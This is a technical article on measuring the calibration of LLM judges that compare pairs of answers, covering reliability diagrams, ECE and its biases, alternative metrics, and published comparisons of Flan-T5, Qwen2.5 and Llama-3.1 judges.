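Li and colleagues trained judges to predict the share of people who prefer each answer. They measured the average squared difference between the judge's probability and that share, but calculated ECE against the majority's choice. Which method was best depended on the measure. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning gave the smaller squared difference (0.076, against 0.084 for temperature scaling), while temperature scaling gave the lower ECE (0.083 against 0.088). The differences are small, and the votes in this test came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the results are better evidence that the choice of target matters than of how well either method predicts human opinion.

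A preference share can be ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with "response sets", where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. If a forced choice splits 50–50, half of the raters might strongly prefer each answer, or all of them might find both answers acceptable and choose arbitrarily. Response sets distinguish these cases, so they can show whether a judge's score of 0.50 for A corresponds to real disagreement or to indifference.

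Disagreement among people also complicates comparisons between judges and people. In the example where 70% of people prefer A, a judge that always chooses A matches the majority every time. A randomly chosen person matches the majority 70% of the time, so 70% is the fairer figure to compare with the judge's 100%. Using the rate at which two randomly chosen people agree, which is only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), would exaggerate the judge's advantage. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) addresses this problem by holding out one rater and comparing both that rater and the judge with the remaining two.

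*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for judges that score code summaries, commit messages and code readability one item at a time. The best judges from the original studies agreed with the pooled human ratings less closely than a held-out human rater did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

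On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo showed an apparent advantage over people at rating how well a summary covered the code, and so did a held-out person put in the judge's place. The summaries had been selected by He and colleagues because the human raters disagreed, which automatically lowers the raters' agreement with each other.

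## Drawing a reliability diagram and computing expected calibration error

Once every comparison has a confidence and a label, a tester can group comparisons with similar confidence and calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence, and expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the diagram to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. Guo and colleagues credit ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht.

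### The procedure

For a judge that chooses between two answers, the steps are:

1. For each comparison, record the judge's confidence and whether its verdict matches the label.
2. Divide the confidence scale into bins. Five bins of width 0.1 cover the range from 0.5 to 1.
3. Put each comparison in the bin that contains its confidence.
4. In each bin, calculate the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right.
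5. Plot accuracy against average confidence, with one point or bar per bin, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.
6. Take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignoring its sign. Multiply it by the bin's share of all comparisons, and add up the results.

The last step gives the ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of comparisons in bin *m*, acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin, and N is the total number of comparisons. An ECE of 0 means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

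Suppose a judge makes 1,000 comparisons with these results:

| Confidence bin | Comparisons | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.081 |
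| All | 1,000 | 0.8345 | 0.6955 | | 0.139 |

The ECE is 0.139. The top bin accounts for 0.081 of that because it has the widest gap and almost half of the comparisons.

ECE uses the average confidence in each bin, not the midpoint. In this example, using the top bin's midpoint of 0.95 would give an ECE of 13.45%. The mistake matters more for judges whose token probabilities are mostly close to 1. If the top bin's average confidence were 0.99, using the midpoint would understate that bin's overconfidence by 4 points.

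### Reading the diagram

The diagram for this judge has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The first point, at a confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.54, is almost on the diagonal. Each later point is further below it, and the last is at a confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.78. A judge is overconfident where its points are below the diagonal and underconfident where they are above it. This judge is right more often when its confidence is higher, but from the first point to the last, its accuracy rises by only 24 percentage points while its confidence rises by 41.

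A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many comparisons are in each bin. A reader who gave this judge's five points equal weight would estimate an average gap of 10.8 percentage points instead of 13.9. Guo and colleagues therefore put a histogram of confidence above each diagram. Radharapu and colleagues print each bin's share of the data on its bar and also show it with colour. Błasiok and Nakkiran draw a curve that is thicker where there are more predictions.

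The counts also help the reader decide which gaps are real. The standard error of a bin's accuracy is approximately

√(acc_m × (1 − acc_m) / n_m)

The standard error is 5 percentage points in each of the two lowest bins and 2 in the top one. The 1-point gap in the lowest bin is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and the 7-point gap in the next bin could also be chance. The 18-point gap in the top bin is nine times its standard error.

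### Average confidence and accuracy set a minimum

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between a judge's average confidence and its overall accuracy. That difference is what remains when the gaps are added with their signs, so that overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in another. ECE drops the signs first, so gaps in different bins can't cancel:

Σ (n_m/N) · |acc_m − conf_m| ≥ |Σ (n_m/N) · (acc_m − conf_m)| = |overall accuracy − average confidence|

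The two sides are equal when the judge is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. The judge in the table is overconfident in all five, so its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, 0.8345 − 0.6955 = 0.139.

If the judge's accuracy in the lowest bin were 0.65 instead of 0.54, it would be underconfident there by 10 points. The ECE would rise to 14.8%, but the difference between average confidence and accuracy would fall to 12.8 points. That difference can even be zero when the ECE is large. The judge in an earlier example was underconfident by 10 points at 60% confidence and overconfident by 10 points at 90%. Its ECE is 10%, although its average confidence equals its accuracy.

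Readers can use this bound to estimate a judge's average confidence, which many papers leave out. Badshah and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.239 on MT-Bench for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using its token probabilities as confidence. The judge's average confidence can therefore be at most 0.731 + 0.239 = 0.970. If the judge was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 0.970, even though it was wrong in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

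### Folded and unfolded diagrams

There are two ways to draw a reliability diagram for a pairwise judge. One is the folded diagram, where the horizontal axis is the confidence in the verdict, from 0.5 to 1, and the vertical axis is the share of verdicts that are right. The worked example uses this folded form, as do the ECE figures from Fathullah and Gales and from Badshah and colleagues.

In an unfolded diagram, the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and shows *p*, the probability that the first answer wins. The vertical axis shows the share of comparisons in which the first answer is better. Landesberg's five-bin table of GPT-5's probabilities contains the data for such a diagram.

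Folding puts comparisons with *p* between 0.8 and 0.9 in the same bin as those with *p* between 0.1 and 0.2, so overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in the other. This happened in the earlier example of a judge whose confidence was calibrated although its *p* wasn't. Its folded ECE is 0, but its unfolded ECE is 10% because *p* is 10 points too high at both 0.8 and 0.2.

With matching bins, the unfolded ECE is therefore always at least as high as the folded ECE. The unfolded diagram can reveal a preference for the first or second position, which would push the points below or above the diagonal, respectively, across the whole range. The folded diagram is useful to someone who wants to accept verdicts above a confidence threshold. A paper should state which version it uses, since the two ECE figures aren't comparable.

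Folding also reduces the number of usable bins. An unfolded diagram can use all ten equal bins from 0 to 1, but folded confidence can't fall below 0.5, so only five of the ten can contain many comparisons. With 15 bins from 0 to 1, the number Guo and colleagues used, folded confidence can fall in only eight, including just the upper half of the lowest one. Radharapu and colleagues use bins of width 0.1 from 0 to 1 for all their methods. The bins below 0.5 can matter for verbalised confidence and for their linear probe, since both can give values there.

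### How the bins change the result

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half of the comparisons in the top bin have a confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.97, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.93. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence is off by 6 points in each half.

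In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also show that for any set of bins, some model could have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. In an experiment with an image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as much with finer bins. They measured error mainly with squared gaps, but the proof also covers ECE.

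Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation, but each has fewer comparisons, so its accuracy is less certain. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

The position of a bin boundary can matter as much as the number of bins. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.801 whenever it is right and 0.799 whenever it is wrong. In a bin from 0.75 to 0.85, its average confidence is almost exactly 0.80 and the ECE is close to 0. If a boundary at 0.80 separates the two values, one bin has an accuracy of 100%, the other has an accuracy of 0%, and the ECE is 32%. Real judges are rarely so extreme, but Błasiok and Nakkiran list among the main defects of ECE that a tiny change in a model's probabilities can change its score drastically.

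Agreement confidence often falls exactly on a bin edge, since ten runs can give only six values, all multiples of 0.1. Guo and colleagues define each bin to include its upper edge, so each value gets its own bin. A program that includes the lower edge would put 0.9 and 1.0 together in the last bin. When confidence takes only a few values, using one bin per value is simpler.

#### Equal width or equal counts

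The bins in the worked example have equal width but very different numbers of comparisons. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that neural networks are usually so confident that one or two bins determine most of the ECE. The alternative is to choose boundaries that put the same number of comparisons in each bin. With 200 comparisons per bin, the judge in the example would have one bin for confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 and two bins entirely above 0.9, where almost half of its verdicts are.

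Roelofs and colleagues simulated data with the same statistical properties as the outputs of ten image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error and could compare estimates with it. Equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did for all three binned measures they tested. Nixon and colleagues found that equal-count bins also gave a more stable ranking of recalibration methods as the number of bins changed from 10 to 50. These results come from image classifiers, but many LLM judges have similarly lopsided confidence scores. However, if hundreds of token probabilities round to 1.000, the tester can't sensibly divide them into equal groups.

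None of these choices matters much for a judge that is overconfident everywhere. Its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy for any set of bins, as long as no bin is underconfident. The judge in the example would still have an ECE of 13.9% with equal-count bins if it remained overconfident in each bin. Binning matters most for judges that are close to calibrated, or that are overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. For these judges, the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", even unintentionally, as *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) warns.

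### Error that appears by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated judge almost always has a measured ECE above 0. The observed accuracy in each bin differs from the true accuracy by chance, and ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these differences add up instead of canceling out.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge is right 75% of the time, and a tester has 350 pairs in five bins of 70. That is the number of JudgeBench pairs that Tian and colleagues use. The observed accuracy in a bin has a standard deviation of about

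√(0.75 × 0.25 / 70) = 0.052

The average absolute difference between a bin's measured accuracy and its true accuracy is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.041. The judge's expected ECE is therefore about 4%, even though its true calibration error is zero. This assumes 75% accuracy in every bin. If the bins' average confidences are instead spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.95, the expected ECE is 3.8%.

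With M bins of equal size and an overall accuracy of *a*, the expected ECE of a calibrated judge is approximately

0.8 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × M / N)

For an accuracy of 75%, this gives:

| Comparisons | ECE by chance, 5 bins in use | ECE by chance, 10 bins in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 350 | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Halving the chance error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of bins raises the error by about 40%, so the same judge can have a higher ECE with ten bins than with five.

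A tester can use simulation to estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated judge would get by chance. The tester keeps the judge's confidence figures but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that a verdict with a confidence of 0.85 counts as right with a probability of 0.85, then calculates the ECE. After a thousand repetitions, the average for the bins in the worked example would be about 1.9%. The observed 13.9% is far more than chance could explain.

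The upward bias is much smaller for badly miscalibrated judges. If a judge is clearly overconfident in every bin, chance widens some gaps and narrows others, and the effects largely cancel. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Small samples therefore mainly make well-calibrated judges look worse than they are.

Small samples also make moderate errors hard to detect. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test for miscalibration with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With fewer than 500 examples, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 examples. They measured error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the thresholds for ordinary ECE may differ somewhat.

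One correction subtracts the expected effect of chance. Kumar and colleagues study a version from meteorology that replaces the squared gap in each bin with

(acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)

In a bin of 70 comparisons from a calibrated judge with 75% accuracy, chance produces an average squared gap of 0.0027. The correction subtracts a term with the same average, so the corrected value averages zero, though it can be negative in a single bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of with the number of bins. The correction applies to squared gaps. For ordinary ECE, they offer a similar adjustment that worked well in experiments but has no such proof.

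### Comparisons that share a text

The chance levels above assume that comparisons are independent, which is often false for pairwise judges. SummEval's 240 comparisons per article reuse the same 16 summaries, so each summary appears in 30 of them. If a judge overrates one fluent but muddled summary, that mistake can cause up to 30 confident errors. An error in the human scores for that summary would affect the labels of the same 30 comparisons.

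The 24,000 SummEval comparisons for each quality therefore provide less evidence than 24,000 unrelated pairs. Suppose the gaps between confidence and correctness have a correlation of 0.05 within an article. The usual formula for clustered data divides the sample size by

1 + (240 − 1) × 0.05 = 12.95

The comparisons then carry about as much information as 1,850 independent ones, so the error bars should be 3.6 times as wide as they would be if we ignored the clustering. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and it probably varies by judge and quality.

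Resampling whole articles gives error bars without having to estimate the correlation. The tester draws 100 articles at random, with replacement, from the 100 in SummEval, keeps all 240 comparisons for each article drawn, and computes the ECE of the new sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the ECE values gives an approximate interval. Kumar and colleagues also used 1,000 resamples for their intervals, but they could resample single images because the images were separate examples. Resampling single SummEval comparisons would make the intervals too narrow.

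Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias. Each new sample adds its own random variation, so the resampled ECEs tend to be higher than the original for a nearly calibrated judge. With clustered data, the simulation of chance error can underestimate how much ECE arises by luck, because it draws every outcome independently.

Fathullah and Gales report their SummEval ECE figures without error bars. Large differences between their judges are probably not due to chance, but readers can't tell whether differences of a point or so are real. The comparisons in their set of 1,056 stories overlap even more, since each story appears in 2,110 of the possible comparisons. To estimate error bars for that set, a tester could resample the stories and keep the comparisons between those drawn.

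### Other measures of calibration error

*Maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, which is 18 points in the worked example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It is very sensitive to small bins. If a bin has four comparisons and an average confidence of 0.55, its accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a gap of 20 points or more is common even for a calibrated judge.

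Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. On this measure, the worked example would score 15.0% instead of 13.9%. Nixon and colleagues recommend it over ordinary ECE, partly because different versions of it gave more consistent results about which models were well calibrated.

Nixon and colleagues introduced *adaptive calibration error*, which uses equal-count bins. It calculates the average gap for each possible answer, then averages the results. A pairwise judge has two possible answers, "first" and "second", whose probabilities add up to 1, so both give the same gaps. For such a judge, adaptive calibration error is therefore the unfolded ECE with equal-count bins.

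Roelofs and colleagues' *monotonic sweep* chooses the number of equal-count bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins before that happened. In their simulations of realistic classifiers, it had the least bias of the measures they tested. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. That may not hold for every LLM judge. With Landesberg's token probabilities, accuracy fell as confidence rose in the middle of the range, though perhaps only by chance.

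*Smoothed ECE* replaces bins with weighted averages. At each confidence level, Błasiok and Nakkiran average the difference between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence over all comparisons, giving the most weight to those with similar confidence. They then average the absolute values of these averages across the confidence scale, with more weight where there are more comparisons. Because there are no bin boundaries, a small change in confidence can't make the calibration error jump suddenly.

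The result still depends on how wide the averaging is. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets the width equal to the resulting error, and a computer can find this width quickly by trial. A badly calibrated judge therefore gets a smoother curve than a well calibrated one. In one of their examples, the ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smoothed version is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. Another measure has the same name but uses a fixed width of 0.01, according to the review.

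The *Kuiper statistic* needs neither bins nor a smoothing width. The tester sorts the comparisons from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of the differences between correctness and confidence. If R_j is 1 when verdict *j* is right and 0 when it is wrong, and S_j is its confidence, the total after *k* comparisons is

C_k = (1/N) × Σ (R_j − S_j), for *j* from 1 to *k*

The total starts at C_0 = 0, and the Kuiper statistic is its highest value minus its lowest:

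Kuiper = max C_k − min C_k

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that the Kuiper statistic equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any continuous stretch of the confidence scale. For the judge in the worked example, the running total of errors falls from 0 to about −0.139, so the Kuiper statistic is about 0.139, the same as the ECE. The two differ when errors go in both directions. For the judge that is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%, the running total rises to about 0.05 and returns to 0, so the Kuiper statistic is about 0.05, half the ECE.

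Chance affects the Kuiper statistic too, but by an amount that is easy to calculate. For a calibrated judge with many independent comparisons, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give an expected value of about

1.6 × √(Σ S_j(1 − S_j)) / N

For 350 pairs at a confidence of about 75%, a calibrated judge would have an average Kuiper statistic of 3.7% by chance alone, compared with an average ECE of 4.1% with five bins and 5.8% with ten. If a tester seeks finer detail by narrowing the bins as data accumulates, leaving only a few comparisons in each, the chance error in ECE never disappears, whereas the Kuiper statistic of a calibrated judge approaches zero.

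Radharapu and colleagues use the Kuiper statistic as their main measure because they consider it more stable than ECE. They also multiply each difference by the judge's confidence, so that errors in high-confidence verdicts count more. This weighting lowers the statistic for the worked example from 13.9% to about 12.4%, so their results aren't directly comparable with unweighted Kuiper statistics from other papers.

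## Flan-T5 and Qwen2.5-Instruct compared

Fathullah and Gales tested two families of open judges on the same summaries, and the family that ranked the summaries better was also more overconfident. The judges were the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which Google released in 2022, and the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024. Both families are old by late 2026, so their exact error figures are a poor guide to current judges. Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Instruct at up to 32 billion parameters on pairs of chatbot answers, and their results help separate the effects of accuracy and confidence on calibration error.

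### Ranking summaries from probabilities

Fathullah and Gales mainly wanted to rank texts with fewer comparisons. As a reference, they first ran each judge on all 240 ordered comparisons for each SummEval article. They took the larger of the two token probabilities as the judge's confidence.

They turned the probabilities into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each summary a score *s*, and the probability that one summary beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

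P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s_i* − *s_j*)))

Two summaries with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better summary a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The original model is fitted to wins and losses, but Fathullah and Gales used a "soft" version fitted to the judge's probabilities, so a verdict at 0.95 separates two scores more than one at 0.60. They then calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the human ratings for each article and averaged the results. The choice of model made little difference, as five variants gave Flan-T5 an average correlation of 42.3 or 42.4 (multiplied by 100, as are the other correlations here).

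To save comparisons, their method begins with a few, estimates the scores, and then asks the judge about the pair most likely to be in the wrong order. If summary *i* is ahead of summary *j*, the estimated probability that their order is wrong is

Φ(−(*μ_i* − *μ_j*) / *σ_ij*)

Here *μ_i* and *μ_j* are the estimated scores, *σ_ij* is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 has a 16% chance of being wrong and a lead of 0.1 has a 42% chance, so the second pair would be compared first. For Flan-T5 on coherence, this rule needed about 28 comparisons per article to reach 90% of the correlation from all 240, while an earlier rule needed about 83.

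In many runs, however, the ranking got worse as Fathullah and Gales added the remaining comparisons. They suspected that overconfidence was part of the reason, so they measured the judges' calibration.

### Flan-T5's calibration error

Flan-T5 had an ECE of 9.80% for coherence, 3.77% for consistency, 9.87% for fluency and 11.86% for relevance. These figures come from treating the two orders of each pair as separate comparisons. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders lowers all four.

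A judge's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. Flan-T5's average confidence was therefore within 12 percentage points of its accuracy on relevance, and within 4 points on consistency. Fathullah and Gales don't explain why it was so much better calibrated on consistency. Flan-T5 may have been right more often on consistency, or less confident, and the ECE alone doesn't show which.

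The consistency error is also the closest to what chance could produce. If the comparisons carry about as much information as 1,850 independent ones, as in the earlier estimate for SummEval, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of nearly 2% with five bins. The other three errors are well above that.

Flan-T5's calibration errors on coherence and fluency were almost identical, but its rankings were much better for coherence, with a correlation of 49.2 compared with 32.5 for fluency. A judge can be worse at one task than another without being worse calibrated on it, as long as it is also less confident on that task.

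### Better rankings, higher calibration error

All three Qwen2.5 judges had a higher average correlation with the human ratings than Flan-T5, and the average rose with size:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 49.2 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.5 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 46.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4 | 48.9 | 38.7 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
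| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.4 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 |

Fathullah and Gales drew reliability diagrams for all four judges on coherence, again treating each order separately. They report that the Qwen2.5 family was more overconfident than Flan-T5 and had a "much higher calibration error".

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is the most useful comparison because it is about the same size as Flan-T5 and ranked coherence about as well (48.5 against 49.2). It was probably right about as often, so its higher calibration error must come mostly from higher confidence. This inference is approximate because rank correlation does not directly measure accuracy on individual pairs. The 14-billion-parameter judge ranked coherence much better than Flan-T5 and was presumably right more often. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence must have exceeded Flan-T5's by more than its accuracy did.

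Overconfidence might also make it harder to tell which rankings to trust. Fathullah and Gales calculated the uncertainty of the estimated scores for each article, then tested whether it could separate the half of the articles with better rankings from the half with worse ones. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Flan-T5 reached 0.641, while the Qwen2.5 judge of the same size reached only 0.608, although its rankings were better. Fathullah and Gales attribute this partly to overconfidence. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 0.657, higher than Flan-T5, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

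A larger Qwen2.5 judge doesn't always produce better rankings either. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) also ranked SummEval summaries with a soft Bradley-Terry model, after averaging the probabilities over both orders. The average correlation was 44.4 for the 3-billion-parameter judge and 42.4 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversational replies, the larger judge did much better, at 53.3 against 35.2.

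For the 7-billion-parameter judge on SummEval coherence, Qian and colleagues raised the correlation from 44.8 to 51.4 by discarding the probabilities and using only which summary won each comparison. This made almost no difference for the 3-billion-parameter judge. Qian and colleagues explain such gaps by noting that a judge's probabilities can contradict each other. For example, a judge may pick summary A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

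### Qwen2.5 on chatbot answers

Badshah and colleagues designed SCOPE to let a judge withhold uncertain verdicts while keeping the error rate among the rest below a limit chosen by the user. They divide the labelled pairs at random into two halves. On the first half, they look for the loosest uncertainty threshold that satisfies

errors among accepted verdicts ≤ *α* × (number of accepted verdicts) − 1

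where *α* is the permitted error rate. With a limit of 10% and 500 accepted verdicts, the first half can contain at most 49 errors. Subtracting one error leaves room for the next, unseen comparison to be wrong. They then apply the threshold to the second half, and repeat the whole procedure with 1,000 random splits.

SCOPE uses probabilities averaged over both orders of the two answers. For comparison, Badshah and colleagues also report results for ordinary token probabilities, with each pair shown once in a random order. They prompt the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order and length. They used 2,000 non-tied pairs from each of three benchmarks and calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins. They later added JudgeBench for the two smaller Qwen2.5 judges.

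Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, for a single order:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1%, 23.9% | 75.7%, 21.0% | 75.1%, 21.8% | 59.6%, 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.2%, 23.4% | 85.0%, 14.0% | 77.9%, 20.7% | 60.0%, 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78.3%, 19.8% | 88.1%, 10.7% | 78.1%, 20.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75.5%, 18.5% | 86.6%, 9.2% | 80.2%, 13.8% | – |

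Most of these errors are higher than any of Flan-T5's on SummEval, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the texts, labels and prompts differ. Badshah and colleagues also didn't test Flan-T5.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With 2,000 independent pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1 percentage point. The real uncertainty on MT-Bench is probably larger, because Zheng and colleagues built it from only 80 questions and many pairs share a question. Averaging over 1,000 splits doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every split divides the same pairs. The half-point difference in ECE between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

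### Almost always near certainty

Badshah and colleagues don't report average confidence, but it can be at most the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is 97 to 99% for the three Qwen2.5 judges on MT-Bench.

Another of their tests suggests that the true averages are not far below these limits. As a simple baseline, they accepted every verdict with a token probability of at least about 0.9 and recorded how many passed and how many of those were wrong. The first column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, and the other two are their results on MT-Bench.

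| Judge | Upper limit on average confidence | Verdicts accepted at 0.9 | Accepted verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 90.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.6% | 95.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 94.0% | 80.9% | 18.4% |

If the judges were calibrated, no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. For the Qwen2.5 judges, at least 20% were wrong, and the threshold removed fewer than 10% of all verdicts. A user who relied on the threshold to find doubtful cases would send very few for review.

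The accepted verdicts must also have been well above the threshold. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, they were right 74.9% of the time. If their average confidence had been 0.92, they would have contributed 15.5 percentage points to the ECE:

0.907 × (0.92 − 0.749) = 0.155

The remaining 9.3% of verdicts would then have to account for the other 8.4 points, so their confidence would have to exceed their accuracy by an average of 90 points. That is impossible when confidence is below 0.9. An average confidence of 0.98 or 0.99 among the accepted verdicts fits the figures much better, because it leaves a gap of roughly 20 to 30 points for the rest.

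The Qwen2.5 judges were hardly better calibrated than they would have been if they had reported 100% confidence every time. A judge that does so has an ECE equal to its error rate. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was wrong in 24.8% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so its ECE would have been 24.8%, and its actual ECE was 23.4%. Across the three main benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 judges had 86 to 94% of the ECE that constant 100% confidence would have given them, compared with 69 to 76% for Llama-3.1.

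### What changes with size

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, ECE fell with each increase in size on all three main benchmarks, mainly because the larger judges were right more often. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 12.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 10.3. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose by 5.2 points and ECE fell by 4.1. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by 3.0 points and ECE fell by 1.7.

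If the judges were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence rose by 1 to 2 points with model size. That would mean the larger judges were less overconfident because they made fewer errors, not because they expressed more doubt.

On JudgeBench, the larger judge was about as accurate as the smaller one and apparently more certain. Accuracy was 59.6% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 60.0% for the 14-billion, barely better than guessing, while ECE rose from 33.5% to 36.7% and the upper limit on average confidence rose from 93.1% to 96.7%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safe and harmful answers, accuracy was about 67% for both judges, and ECE was nearly the same, at 26.8% for the smaller one and 26.1% for the larger.

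Confidence also changed very little with the difficulty of the benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter judge was 25 points less accurate on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, but the upper limit on its average confidence was only 2.3 points lower. When confidence changes this little, ECE mostly measures how hard the questions are. This judge's ECE was 14.0% on RewardBench and 36.7% on JudgeBench, so readers can learn little about a judge from an ECE reported without its benchmark.

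Llama-3.1-70B is an exception to the link between accuracy and ECE. On MT-Bench it was about as accurate as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (75.5% against 75.2%), but its ECE was almost 5 points lower. It also had a lower ECE than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MT-Bench and RewardBench, despite being less accurate on both. The reason must be that Llama was less confident, which is consistent with the smaller share of its verdicts that passed the 0.9 threshold.

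A small judge can have a lower ECE than a much larger one. Badshah and colleagues tested Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 that its developers had fine-tuned to compare pairs of answers. Its ECE was 16.1% on MT-Bench, 5.9% on RewardBench and 17.5% on Chatbot Arena, all lower than that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its accuracy was within about 2 points of the larger judge's on all three.

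### Why the two families might differ

Flan-T5 and Qwen2.5-Instruct differ in architecture, training and the prompts they received. Neither study varied one of these while holding the others fixed, so the cause of Qwen2.5's greater overconfidence is unknown.

Flan-T5's encoder can use the whole prompt to represent each token. A decoder-only model such as Qwen2.5 uses only the text up to that token, so it processes Summary A without any information from Summary B. This could affect which summary it chooses, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the model more confident. Llama-3.1 is also decoder-only, and it was noticeably less overconfident than a Qwen2.5 judge of the same accuracy. A decoder-only design could therefore contribute to overconfidence, but it doesn't determine how overconfident a judge is.

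The prompts also differed. Fathullah and Gales' Qwen2.5 prompt for stories has a system message and an instruction to answer only with a label, while their Flan-T5 prompt has neither. The set-up can change a judge's results. Fathullah and Gales obtained an average correlation of 47.1 and Qian and colleagues 42.4, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the same summaries and the same type of ranking model. The two studies handled presentation order differently and may have used different prompts. Fathullah and Gales suggest averaging over several prompts to reduce overconfidence, but they didn't try it.

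The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 was also very overconfident with Badshah and colleagues' quite different prompt. This evidence is weaker, though, because some of the confidence they measured could come from reading the label probabilities at a position where the judge would normally write a bracket.

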